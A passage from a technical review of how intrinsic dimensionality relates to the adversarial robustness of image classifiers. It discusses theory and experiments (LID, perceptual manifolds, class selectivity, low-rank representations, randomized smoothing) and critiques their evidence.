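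The AUC of this measure in a 28-layer Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 varied greatly with both layer and attack. The first two attacks in the table are versions of PGD, FAB looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square alters random square regions without using gradients.

| Layer | PGD, any wrong class | PGD, chosen class | FAB | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.6% | 59.2% | 50.1% | 62.8% |
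| 7 | 88.7% | 96.1% | 53.5% | 55.3% |
| 28 | 100.0% | 43.0% | 31.1% | 27.7% |

All four attacks fooled the network on more than 99% of images, yet FAB and Square hardly changed the tail energy at layer 7. At the last layer, one attack raised tail energy and the other three tended to lower it. Rezaei left it to future work to study attackers who deliberately keep tail energy low.

In an adversarially trained version of the network, the tail energies of clean and attacked images overlapped heavily in every layer examined. Siddiqui and Breuel's plots of a robust ResNet-50 showed a similar overlap. The overlap could be a result of robustness rather than its cause, because a network that resists small changes to its input will tend to keep attacked activations close to clean ones. The adversarially trained version also used different non-linear units from the standard version and trained on additional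 generated images.

LID is even less informative about why networks differ in robustness, because the detection studies use it to compare inputs within a single network. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, every attack cut accuracy to about 11% or less, so there was hardly any difference in robustness to explain. A detector's AUC doesn't measure robustness either, since attacked images can be as easy to detect in a network they fool 5% of the time as in one they fool 95% of the time.

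## Geometric theory, and its test across networks of differing robustness

A theory of why some networks are more robust than others has to explain how dimension helps an attacker and which dimension differs between robust and fragile networks. Theorists have proposed the dimension of the data, the number of pixels, the difference between the two, and most recently the dimension of the region of input space that a network assigns to a class.

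### Dimension of the data

Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues (2016), in *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality*, studied a classifier that gives a test image the label of the closest stored image. They proved that the higher the local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around the test image, the less an attacker has to alter it to make a different stored image the closest.

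*An alternative proof of the vulnerability of k-NN classifiers* (Furon, 2020) gives a shorter proof of a related result, which makes the reason easier to see. The number of stored images within a small distance r of the test image grows roughly in proportion to r^LID. If the hundredth-nearest image is at distance 1, the nearest is at about (1/100)^(1/LID), which is 0.1 when LID is 2 and 0.955 when LID is 100. In high dimensions, the hundredth neighbour is barely further away than the first, so an attacker can swap their order by moving the test image slightly.

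Furon lets the attacker move the stored image, which leaves all the other distances unchanged. Amsaleg and colleagues let the attacker move the test image straight towards its k-th neighbour, which changes its distance to every stored image. They show that in a large enough dataset, it is sufficient to cover a fraction of the distance just above

1 − (2k)^(−2/LID)

For the hundredth neighbour, the two formulas give the following fractions:

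| LID | Moving the stored image | Moving the test image |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20.6% | 41.1% |
| 50 | 8.8% | 19.1% |
| 100 | 4.5% | 10.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 1.1% |

The theorem for moving the test image assumes Euclidean distance, an LID that varies continuously around the image, and a dataset that grows without limit while k stays fixed. It covers only moves of less than half the distance, so for the hundredth neighbour it applies only when LID is above about 15.

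That last assumption limits what the theorem implies about labels. As the dataset grows, the hundredth neighbour gets ever closer to the test image. If there is any gap between the cats and the dogs, all hundred nearest neighbours of a cat will eventually be cats, and changing their order won't change the label. The theorem is about the ranking of neighbours, so it implies a misclassification only where classes touch or overlap. The later version of the work, *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020), explicitly covers rankings in systems that retrieve the stored items most similar to a query.

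The experiments in the 2016 report support the trend. On artificial data with 2 to 1,000 dimensions and up to a billion points, the smallest sufficient move shrank as either the dimension or the number of points grew. On a billion image descriptors, only 22 of 10,000 test points needed a larger move than the formula gives. On features that deep networks had computed from ImageNet and CIFAR-10 images, the required move again shrank as LID rose, but more slowly than the formula predicts. Amsaleg and colleagues attribute the slower decline to the smaller datasets.

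They only conjecture that the trend extends to the deep networks' own classifications. Even if it does, the trend alone can't explain imperceptible attacks. Researchers estimate that natural images of one class have about 20 dimensions. At that number, the formula predicts that an attack would move an image 41% of the way to another, which anyone would notice.

### Number of pixels

Other arguments concern the space that contains the images. They use concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. If a set fills half the volume of a cube with thousands of dimensions, nearly every point outside the set is very close to it.

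Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, review these arguments. The strongest is a theorem by Shafahi and colleagues, which applies even to a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean images. Take any classifier that assigns a class less than half of the cube of possible images. The probability that an image of this class is either misclassified already or within Euclidean distance ε of an image with a different label is at least

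1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class's images reach anywhere in the cube. If the images were spread evenly over the whole cube, U would be 1, and a change of length 1 would be enough for at least 99.3% of them. For comparison, two random CIFAR-10-sized noise images are about 22.6 apart, and the usual budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a change of length 1.74.

The length in this bound doesn't depend on the number of pixels, n. As n grows, a change of fixed length spreads over more pixels, so the mean squared change per pixel falls in proportion to 1/n.

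The difficulty is that U can be very large. If the images of a class are spread evenly over a fraction v of the cube, U is 1/v. When v is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, the formula guarantees nothing until ε reaches about 8.5, five times the length that the usual budget allows. If photographs of cats vary along only 20 directions, they fill no volume, so U is infinite and the theorem guarantees nothing.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested the assumption by shrinking high-resolution photographs to several smaller sizes, which changes the number of pixels while keeping the content. As the resolution rose, the share of the cube that each class occupied shrank exponentially, so real images fit the theorem's assumption less well as they gain pixels. Earlier theoretical work had shown that this kind of shrinkage is necessary for a robust classifier to exist, though it doesn't guarantee one.

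Yet attacks became easier as the resolution rose, both in standard networks and in ones designed for robustness. Forcing a particular wrong label was only slightly harder than forcing any wrong label, and the difference shrank as the resolution rose. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data or the networks are responsible.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, had already argued that the vulnerability comes from the networks. They start from Goodfellow and colleagues' calculation, in which an attacker who changes each input by ε shifts a unit by ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs. Engineers normally give a unit with d inputs random starting weights of average size about 1/√d, to keep its activation in a normal range. The shift is then proportional to ε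 · d/√d, or ε · √d, so it grows with the square root of the number of inputs rather than with the number itself. For the same change per pixel, it is about seven times as large for an ImageNet picture (150,528 values) as for a CIFAR-10 picture (3,072).

They prove this for nearly all the common architectures of the time, but only before training. In their experiments, the dependence on image size persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but disappeared when they penalised large gradients strongly enough. On this account, more pixels make a network fragile only if training doesn't keep its gradients small.

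### The gap between data and pixels

*Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) examines the gap between the intrinsic dimension of the data and the number of pixels. It distinguishes attacks that move an image along the surface where the data lie, which a person could notice, from attacks that move it off that surface. For two-layer ReLU networks, it proves that a larger gap doesn't harm accuracy on ordinary images but makes the network more vulnerable to attacks off the surface.

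A network with two inputs shows how this can happen. Suppose it computes the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and x₂ is 0 in every training image. The training signal for w₂ is proportional to x₂, so w₂ never changes from its random starting value. This doesn't affect the score on test images, where x₂ is also 0, but an attacker can change the score by altering x₂. Photographs have thousands of directions in which they hardly vary, such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, and an attacker can use all of them together.

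These arguments help explain why attacks on images are easy, but not why one network resists attacks better than another. A standard and a robust CIFAR-10 network receive the same photographs, each with 3,072 values, so the number of pixels, the dimension of the data and the gap between them are the same for both networks.

### Perceptual manifolds

Salvatore and colleagues instead study the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, which training can change. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for that class. To sample it, they give every pixel a random value between 0 and 1, then climb the gradient of the class's log probability until the network's confidence exceeds 90%, clipping pixel values to keep them between 0 and 1.

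They repeated this up to a million times and computed the participation ratio and the TwoNN estimate of the resulting images. They left out networks with masked gradients because the climb would have been much slower. Some robust networks needed added noise or momentum to reach the threshold, and the climb failed altogether for two network-class pairs.

The participation ratio of about 3,060 for CIFAR-10 comes from a standard Wide ResNet that is 94.8% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under attack. On ImageNet, where Salvatore and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.8, a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio of more than 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for the photographs in a class.

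They found much the same in CLIP, which learned from captions rather than a fixed list of classes. CLIP represents images and texts as vectors, so they defined the manifold for a text as all images whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's vector. The participation ratio for "a photo of a bedroom" was above 135,000, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for a meaningless control prompt, "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg".

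The control rules out the explanation that the dimension is high because bedrooms are a varied concept. It also means that the measurement provides little evidence about how CLIP represents bedrooms in particular. The threshold of 0.6 adds to this doubt because it excludes practically all the real photographs that CLIP classifies correctly. Ordinary photographs typically reach a similarity of only about 0.3 with a simple description of their content, and white noise reaches 0.25. The result shows that an optimiser can drive CLIP to an extreme response from almost any starting image, whatever the text.

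### Distance to an ellipsoid

To connect dimension with fragility, Salvatore and colleagues model the perceptual manifold as a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube, then ask how far a random image is from it.

Each pixel of the random image and of the ellipsoid's centre is a random number between 0 and 1, so the squared difference between corresponding pixels averages 1/6. The ellipsoid extends in only d of the D directions. In the other D − d directions it is flat, so none of its points are closer to the image than its centre is, and each of these directions contributes the full 1/6 to the squared distance.

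In the d directions where the ellipsoid does extend, the image is typically √(d/6) from the centre. The ellipsoid reaches out by about R, the root mean square of its semi-axes, and only the remainder counts. The expected squared distance is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + (max{0, √(d/6) − R})²

With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the first term is about 509. The second is 0, because √(20/6) is about 1.8, which is smaller than the semi-axes in the simulation (between 6 and 30). Two random images have an average squared distance of 512, so a random image is almost as far from a 20-dimensional ellipsoid as it is from another random image.

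For an ellipsoid that extends in all 3,072 directions, the first term vanishes. With those semi-axes, R is about 19.3, so the second term is (22.6 − 19.3)², or about 11. But Salvatore and colleagues report a distance of about 50 for this case. The discrepancy comes from treating the ellipsoid as a sphere of radius R, which ignores the extra distance along its short axes. Solving for the nearest point on the ellipsoid itself gives about 52, which agrees with their figure. The correction doesn't affect the main trend, since 52 is still far below 509.

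These distances are too large to account for adversarial examples. An attack with the usual budget changes a CIFAR-10 image by a squared length of at most 3. In the model, even the full-dimensional ellipsoid is much farther away than that, and the first term alone exceeds 3 whenever d is below about 3,054. The model would therefore predict that a network with a dimension of 250, and so a squared distance of about 470, is practically immune, but real networks with about that dimension still misclassify more than a quarter of images under attack. The ellipsoid explains why a higher dimension should bring a region closer, other things being equal, but it doesn't predict how robust a network will be.

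### The comparison of 18 networks

The theory predicts that more robust networks have perceptual manifolds of lower dimension, and that those manifolds are further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues tested both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack.

Dimension fell clearly as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had an average participation ratio of about 250 and a TwoNN estimate of about 150, compared with about 10 and 24 for natural images. The figures for the "dog" class in four of the networks show how steep the fall is:

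| Robust accuracy of the network | Participation ratio, "dog" |
|---|---|
| 0% | about 3,060 |
| 43.2% | 1,397 |
| 60.0% | 307 |
| 71.1% | 133 |

For other classes, the participation ratio fell much less at first. In the network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the ratio for "frog" was still 3,016, nearly the same as in the standard network. Reaching that level of robustness evidently didn't require every class to occupy fewer dimensions.

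To test the second prediction, they measured how far each noise image had moved by the time it reached the threshold. The squared distance was close to zero for the manifolds of highest dimension and rose to about 600 for those of lowest dimension. They also found both trends among ImageNet networks.

The images collected from the standard network looked like noise, whichever class it assigned them to. In the most robust of the four networks, some images for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and these classes had participation ratios of only 80 to 140. But the main directions in which the images varied matched those of natural photographs only slightly better than chance.

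### What the starting noise contributes

The predictions about dimension and distance are not fully independent. If a noise image needs to move only slightly before the network classifies it as a cat with 90% confidence, the image that Salvatore and colleagues keep is still almost the same noise. A million images of pure noise would have a measured participation ratio of about 3,063, slightly below 3,072 because the sample is finite, and the standard network's figure is about 3,060. At ImageNet's size, a million noise images would give about 131,000, and the reported figure is over 130,000. For standard networks, the measured dimension is therefore almost exactly that of the starting noise, and it is high because the distance is short.

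If someone instead started from photographs of dogs and changed each one just enough for the standard network to assign a 90% probability to "cat", the changes would be tiny, so the participation ratio would stay close to that of dog photographs, about 10. These images would belong to the same "cat" region as the altered noise. The region therefore doesn't have a single participation ratio, because the value depends on which part of it is sampled.

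Salvatore and colleagues partly address this. They repeated the climb for the "truck" class from natural images and found that the distances were slightly shorter than those from noise and correlated strongly with them. The trend in distance therefore also holds near natural images, where attacks happen, but they don't report the dimension of the images they reached this way. Starting from noise is a sensible way to survey the whole input space, since nearly all of it looks like noise, and it shows that a standard network gives confident labels near almost every point there. Describing this finding about distance as a dimension of 3,060 adds little.

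In the robust networks, the climb is long enough to change the images substantially, so their lower participation ratios do reflect something about the network. The noise gains large-scale patterns, which many of the images seem to share, and this concentrates the images' variance in fewer directions. The images' power spectra support this interpretation. For standard networks, power is spread evenly across spatial frequencies, as in white noise, and it shifts towards coarse patterns as robustness rises.

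The 90% threshold also complicates the comparison, because robust networks aren't usually that confident. An attack succeeds as soon as any wrong class overtakes the right one, well before a chosen class reaches 90%. This probably explains how a typical "truck" image can be hundreds of units of squared distance away for a network that still mislabels some pictures after a change of 3. Salvatore and colleagues acknowledge the difference in confidence, but the 80% threshold they used on ImageNet is also above the robust networks' usual level. Repeating the comparison with a threshold matched to each network's usual confidence would show how much of the trend depends on the threshold.

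### Correlation and cause

Salvatore and colleagues point out that none of the 18 networks was trained to reduce the dimension of its perceptual manifolds, so the correlation isn't a result of design. They checked that the order of the networks stayed the same with fewer samples. On ImageNet, they kept only networks with at least 70% clean accuracy, which makes it less likely that general quality explains the trend.

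None of these checks rules out a common cause. The robust networks in the ranking rely on variants of adversarial training, and the best ones also use large amounts of synthetic training data. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show that for small budgets, training on a mixture of clean and attacked images is equivalent to penalising large gradients. When gradients are small, each change to the pixels has less effect on the network's answer, which makes the network harder to attack. It also means that noise has to be moved further to reach 90% confidence, so shared patterns can build up more and lower the participation ratio. Small gradients could therefore cause the robustness, the greater distance and the lower dimension.

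A network can also be robust when its regions are nearly full-dimensional. Suppose a classifier labels an image "light" if its average brightness is above 0.5 and "dark" otherwise, and all real images have an average of either 0.2 or 0.8. Each region fills half the cube and extends in every direction, so its participation ratio is close to 3,072. But robustness depends on where the boundary lies relative to the images, and here an attacker has to change every pixel by 0.3, almost ten times the usual budget, to change a label.

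Brightness is an easy case, because people would also call most of those images light or dark. Salvatore and colleagues' claim is about concepts such as "cat", for which people accept only a tiny part of the input space. Perhaps no network can keep ten such classes well apart without shrinking their regions. The correlation they report is compatible with this stronger claim, but it is not enough to establish that robustness, in their words, "cannot be attained" without a lower dimension.

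The trend also can't be carried over to hidden layers. Rajput (2026), in *Supervised Learning Has a Geometric Blind Spot*, trained small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 with and without PGD attacks. Adversarial training cut the representation's sensitivity to pixel changes, measured by the overall size of its gradients, from 34.6 to 3.0. Its intrinsic dimension was 42.3 without adversarial training and 44.1 with it. This is weak evidence, because Rajput didn't measure dimension again when he retrained the networks from new random starts. But it fits the gradient explanation, in which adversarial training can reduce sensitivity without making the hidden layers use fewer dimensions.

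Comparing classes within one network would test the theory better than adding more networks to the plot. In the network with 43.2% robust accuracy, the "frog" region has more than twice the participation ratio of the "dog" region, though the architecture, training data and exposure to attacks are the same for both. If the geometry explains robustness, attacks should need smaller changes to make the network classify other images as frogs than as dogs. Salvatore and colleagues compare each class's dimension with its distance from random noise and with the robust accuracy of the whole network, but not with the size of the changes needed to reach that class.

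## Training experiments in which dimensionality changes

Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 already trained networks, which couldn't separate cause from correlation. A training experiment can come closer. Researchers train the same architecture several times, varying one term in the training objective or one property of the training images, and measure each network's dimension and robustness. If dimension falls but robustness doesn't rise, lower dimension isn't enough to make a network robust. If the two change together, the result is harder to interpret, because a new objective rarely changes only dimension.

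The main experiments of this kind date from 2018 to 2022. Those that measured accuracy under attack mostly used FGSM and PGD, which are weaker than AutoAttack.

### Making units more or less selective

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, varied how strongly each unit responds to one class over the others. They treated each filter as a unit and averaged its output over the whole image. The unit's class selectivity index is

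SI = (μmax − μrest) / (μmax + μrest)

where μmax is its average activation for the class that activates it most and μrest is its average activation for all the other classes. If these are 4 and 1, the index is 3/5 = 0.6. A unit that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds to a single class scores 1.

A unit can carry class information and still have a low index. One that outputs 1 for five of ten classes and 0 for the other five has an index of only 0.38, even though it separates the two groups perfectly.

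To control selectivity, Leavitt and Morcos trained networks to minimise the usual classification loss minus α times the average index. A positive α makes units more selective and a negative α makes them less so. They averaged the index within each layer first and then across layers, so that the late layers, which have more units, didn't dominate. They left out the output layer, which has to be selective for the network to classify anything.

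They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on TinyImageNet and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they trained 20 networks from different random starts, or five for ResNet-50.

Lower selectivity made networks more robust to ordinary image corruption. Leavitt and Morcos tested the ResNet-18s on images with 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise or altered contrast, at five levels of severity. Average accuracy was 13.5% without the extra term and 17% with α at −2. Accuracy improved for all 15 corruptions, and for 14 of 15 in ResNet-50 and 14 of 19 in ResNet-20. The benefit remained when they divided each network's accuracy by its accuracy on clean images, so it wasn't just a result of better classification in general.

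The order reversed under FGSM and PGD attacks, with the more selective networks keeping more of their accuracy as the attacks became stronger. They did worse only under very weak attacks, because high selectivity lowers accuracy on clean images.

Leavitt and Morcos also tested the reverse, whether training for robustness changes selectivity. After excluding "dead" units, which no longer responded to anything, they found that training on PGD images made units more selective. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, made units less selective.

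### Dimension in the selective networks

Leavitt and Morcos measured dimension by counting the principal components needed to explain 95% of the variance in a layer's activations, then dividing by the number of units. The more selective networks had lower-dimensional representations of clean images in every layer of ResNet-20, but only up to about the ninth layer of ResNet-18. The two-nearest-neighbour estimate of dimension gave similar results.

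They then subtracted the disturbed activations from the clean ones and measured the dimension of the differences. It was higher in the less selective networks. In the early layers, it was also much higher for attacks than for corruptions.

Leavitt and Morcos attribute the attack results to how consistently an attacker can shift each unit. They measured how strongly each unit's activation depends on the pixels and found that this dependence varied less between images in the less selective networks. In a more selective network, a unit that is easy to shift in one image may hardly move in another. An attacker can therefore reliably shift more units at once in a less selective network, which Leavitt and Morcos describe as a larger attack surface.

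In an earlier workshop paper, *On the relationship between class selectivity, dimensionality, and robustness* (2020), they wrote that high-dimensional representations "may induce adversarial vulnerability". The later paper concludes more firmly that higher dimensionality and more consistent sensitivity make networks vulnerable.

The experiment shows that changing the selectivity term changes robustness, but it doesn't isolate dimension as the reason, because the term also changed how sensitive the networks were to their input. Leavitt and Morcos found that a small change to the pixels altered the output less in the more selective networks, which would make them harder to attack regardless of their dimension. Sensitivity and dimension needn't change together, as Rajput found in vision transformers. A fairer test of dimension would compare networks that are equally sensitive but have different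 dimensions.

The networks with lower-dimensional early layers were less robust to corrupted images, which is a further problem for any simple link between low dimensionality and robustness. If low dimensionality does protect a network, it doesn't protect it against every kind of disturbance.

The dimension of the differences is also hard to interpret. Leavitt and Morcos suggest it is higher for attacks because attacks target the directions that matter for the class. But brightening every image probably shifts their activations in similar directions, while an attack makes a different change to each image. The differences could therefore span more directions under attack even if none of those directions affected the class. Random noise of the same size as the attack would be a better comparison.

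The attack in this analysis also used much less than its stated budget of 16/255. It took 40 steps of 0.0001, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, no pixel could change by more than 0.004, or about 1/255.

Leavitt and Morcos checked whether masked gradients could explain the robustness of the selective networks. A network has masked gradients when its gradients don't reliably indicate which input changes would fool it, so an attack that follows them fails even though the network is still vulnerable. To test for this, they computed attacks on networks trained without the selectivity term and tried them on the others. The selective networks again did better when the perturbations were large, so masked gradients are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

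### Forcing activations into fewer dimensions

Sanyal, Kanade and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via Deep Low-Rank Representations*, changed dimension more directly. During training, they attached a side branch to a hidden layer. The branch contains a matrix W whose rank can't exceed r, and it adds this penalty to the loss:

(1/n) · Σ ‖Wᵀ(aᵢ + b) − (aᵢ + b)‖²

Here a₁, …, aₙ are the activations for n images, and b is a learned shift. The branch can reproduce an activation exactly only if the shifted activation lies in a subspace of at most r dimensions. Training therefore pushes the activations towards such a subspace. The network could also reduce the penalty by shrinking all its activations towards zero, so a second penalty keeps their lengths close to 1. The network does not use the branch to classify test images.

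Sanyal and colleagues placed one branch just before the output layer and set r to 100. In some networks, they added a second branch before the last block of layers, where the activations have 16,384 units, and set r to 500. They trained all the networks on clean images only.

They tested the networks with 20 steps of PGD on CIFAR-10. In the direct attacks, they used the gradients of the network under test. In the transferred attacks, they computed the changes on a standard network and applied them to the low-rank one. The table gives the accuracy that remained:

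| Network | Clean | Direct, 8/255 | Transferred, 8/255 | Direct, 20/255 | Transferred, 20/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 95.4% | 31.0% | – | 4.5% | – |
| ResNet-50, one branch | 95.4% | 78.5% | 56.8% | 76.6% | 20.6% |
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.6% | 26.7% | – | 2.3% | – |
| ResNet-18, one branch | 94.9% | 31.3% | 60.8% | 15.7% | 23.6% |
| ResNet-18, two branches | 94.5% | 37.6% | 62.5% | 23.6% | 25.8% |

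The ResNet-50 result looks remarkable for a network not trained on attacked images. Sanyal and colleagues included the transferred attacks because a low-rank structure might mask gradients, and they concluded that their networks were more robust in both settings.

For ResNet-50, though, the transferred attack lowered accuracy more than the direct one. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as well as one who works from a different network, so the direct attack must have missed input changes that would have fooled ResNet-50, which is a typical sign of masked gradients. The network's true robust accuracy is therefore at most 56.8% at a budget of 8/255 and 20.6% at 20/255, and a stronger attack might lower both figures considerably.

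ResNet-18 shows no such reversal in the table, and its gains are much smaller. But a reversal did appear when Sanyal and colleagues used DeepFool, an attack that searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Fooling the one-branch ResNet-18 on 99% of images took changes averaging 17% of the image's length when DeepFool attacked it directly, but only 4.7% when the changes were computed on the standard network. Fooling the standard network took 1.6%, so the low-rank network may still be harder to fool, but by much less than the direct attack suggests.

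PGD also seems to have been weak in these tests. The standard networks kept 31% and 27% accuracy at a budget of 8/255, whereas the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested with AutoAttack kept none. One possible reason, which Sanyal and colleagues noticed, is that some images that had fooled a network were classified correctly again after more steps. An attack that always runs for a fixed number of steps can miss these earlier successes.

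Tests with random noise don't use gradients, so masked gradients can't affect them. When each pixel had a 40% chance of receiving strong noise, the ResNet-18 with one branch was 75.1% accurate, compared with 57.7% for the standard version. The branch seems to make the network less sensitive to at least some disturbances.

Leavitt and Morcos's results might suggest the opposite, since their lower-dimensional networks were less robust to corruption. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they changed dimension in different layers and by different methods. But a drop in dimension alone isn't enough to predict how robust a network will be to noise.

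### A strict limit on dimension

Sanyal and colleagues also tried a permanent bottleneck, which tests dimension more directly than the side branch does. The bottleneck is a linear layer of limited rank that every activation must pass through, including those of attacked images. The side branch only encourages clean activations to stay near a subspace and does not prevent an attack from pushing them out of it at test time.

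Fooling a ResNet-18 on half of the images took about twice as much noise when the network had side branches as when it was standard or had a bottleneck. The bottleneck version was sometimes less robust than the standard one. If low dimension were what protected the network, the bottleneck should have worked at least as well as the side branches.

Sanyal and colleagues attribute this to training. Early on, a bottleneck can block useful gradients from reaching the layers before it, while the side branch only adds a gradient of its own. If they are right, the benefit depends on how the penalty affects learning, and a low-dimensional output alone isn't enough to produce it.

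A layer with a low-dimensional output might still not be robust. The linear unit of Goodfellow and colleagues has a one-dimensional output, yet an attacker can shift that output a long way. Robustness depends on how the layer responds to the pixels as well as on how many dimensions its output has.

The standard networks' last hidden layer also had few dimensions to begin with. On CIFAR-10, about ten directions contained most of the variance, and the side branch mainly removed the small remainder. Such a small change in the clean representation seems unlikely to explain a rise from 31.0% to 78.5% in accuracy under attack. The change might matter if attacks exploit those leftover directions, which could be tested by removing them from a standard network.

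Sanyal and colleagues compared the branch with methods that restrict the weights instead. For ResNet-50 at 8/255, limiting how far each layer can stretch its input raised accuracy under attack from 31.0% to 43.8%, while removing 70% of the weights lowered it to 14.5%. They conclude that reducing the dimension of the representation is much more effective than reducing the dimension of the weights. But this conclusion relies on the branch's 78.5% accuracy under the direct attack, which the transferred attack shows to be too high.

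### Training on low-rank images

Researchers can simplify the images instead of the activations. In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*, Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) treated each colour channel of an image as a matrix of pixel values. They split the matrix into components using singular value decomposition, then rebuilt it from only the k largest, which makes the picture look blurred when k is low.

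ResNet-50s were trained on such images and tested on ordinary ones. The attack was 20 steps of PGD toward a chosen wrong class, with a budget of 4/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, full rank | 78.35% | 95.87% |
| ImageNet, rank 100 | 73.99% | 81.81% |
| ImageNet, rank 50 | 70.16% | 73.99% |
| ImageNet, rank 30 | 69.07% | 73.19% |
| CIFAR-10, full rank | 95.21% | 99.93% |
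| CIFAR-10, rank 20 | 95.41% | 99.70% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 10 | 94.90% | 99.43% |
| CIFAR-10, rank 5 | 91.54% | 99.27% |

On ImageNet, low-rank training made the attack less successful but also reduced clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, it made almost no difference to the attack. The reason is unclear. Rank 5 is about 16% of the maximum for a 32-by-32 CIFAR-10 image, and rank 30 is about 13% for a 224-by-224 ImageNet image, so the share of components kept doesn't explain the difference by itself.

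Even the ImageNet networks weren't robust in the usual sense. When an attack fails to produce the class the attacker chose, the network may still give another wrong answer. Jere and colleagues also report a "recovery rate", which appears to be the share of attacked images that the network still classified correctly. It was never above 8.6%. They note that adversarial training works better.

The rank of each image also differs from the dimension of a collection of images. Any 32-by-32 image of rank 1 is the product of a column of 32 numbers and a row of 32 numbers, so the set of all such images has an intrinsic dimension of 63. But these images span all 1,024 dimensions of pixel space. Training on low-rank images therefore doesn't guarantee a low participation ratio even for the data, and Jere and colleagues didn't measure the dimension of the hidden layers.

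The gain on ImageNet may come from removing fine detail that standard networks rely on. Jere and colleagues found that standard ImageNet networks became much more accurate as the rank of the test images rose from 50 to 100, although the added components contained little that people would find meaningful. Adversarially trained networks depended less on these components, and their accuracy on some of the low-rank images was more than 20 percentage points higher.

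### Guarantees from low-dimensional data

A certified result comes with a proof that no attack within a given distance can change the label, so masked gradients can't inflate it. Awasthi, Jain and colleagues (2020) used the low dimension of image data to improve such guarantees in *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations*.

They started from randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the label can't change within a Euclidean distance of

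(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of the most common and second most common answers. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5 and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed distance is 0.64. Because the method estimates the probabilities from samples, the guarantee holds with high probability, not with certainty.

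More noise gives a larger guarantee, provided the network can still classify the image correctly. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, but 200 principal components for each colour channel capture most of their content. Awasthi and colleagues therefore project every image onto these 600 directions before the network classifies it, which removes the noise in the other 2,472. The projection shortens the noise from about 55σ to about 24σ, so σ can be roughly 2.3 times as large for the same amount of remaining noise.

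They typically used about half of this possible increase in their experiments. Certifying at least 35% of CIFAR-10 test images at a distance of 1.0 lowered clean accuracy to about 50% with an earlier smoothing method, but only to about 65% with the projection. The earlier method was better at very small distances because the projection loses some detail.

The projection also helps when the budget limits each coordinate separately. A change of at most ε in each of 3,072 coordinates can have a length of up to 55.4ε. Awasthi and colleagues proved that, with a projection chosen for such changes, the length remaining after projection is at most 30.2ε. The same Euclidean guarantee then covers changes about 1.8 times as large per coordinate. The coordinates are strengths of wave patterns in the image instead of pixel values, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the usual pixel budgets.

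This is good evidence that low-dimensional data can help a defence, but it is less informative about why networks differ in robustness. The projection acts on the input, and the guarantee improves because the network can tolerate more noise. The method does not require the hidden layers to have fewer dimensions.

### Imposing a particular spectrum

Robustness may depend on how the variance is distributed rather than on whether the dimension is low. In the visual cortex of mice, the nth eigenvalue of the neurons' activity is roughly proportional to 1/n. In *On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, Nassar, Sokol and colleagues imposed this pattern on artificial networks and report that it made the networks more robust to adversarial attacks. They also conclude that the representations in the intermediate layers matter for this effect.

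Imposing a 1/n spectrum can raise or lower a layer's dimension. It raises the participation ratio if the eigenvalues originally fall faster than 1/n, because it spreads the variance over more directions, and lowers the ratio if they fall more slowly. In the earlier example of 1,000 eigenvalues, this spectrum gave a participation ratio of about 34, far from both the minimum of 1 and the maximum of 1,000. A benefit from this spectrum would therefore suggest that an intermediate dimension is best, or that the smaller eigenvalues matter in a way that a single number for dimension can't capture.

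### Low rank and spurious features

A low-dimensional representation can also mean that a network has learned too little. Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with coloured backgrounds. The colour indicated the digit in most training images, and they varied the share of exceptions. The effective rank of the penultimate layer fell as this share fell. They report the same trend for CIFAR-10 images when the type of corruption indicated the class, in both a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer.

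The largest singular values were about the same or slightly larger in the network trained on biased images, but the rest decreased much faster. This makes sense if colour alone is enough to classify 99% of the training images, because the network then gains little from learning the many features that describe a digit's shape.

Park and colleagues next lowered the rank on purpose, to see whether this would increase the reliance on colour. They added a term to the loss that rewards units for duplicating each other:

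−Σ Cᵢⱼ², summed over all pairs of different units i and j

Cᵢⱼ is the correlation between the activations of units i and j across a batch of images. An uncorrelated pair of units contributes nothing to the sum, while a perfectly correlated pair contributes −2 because the sum counts each pair in both orders. The layer has fewer independent directions the more its units duplicate each other.

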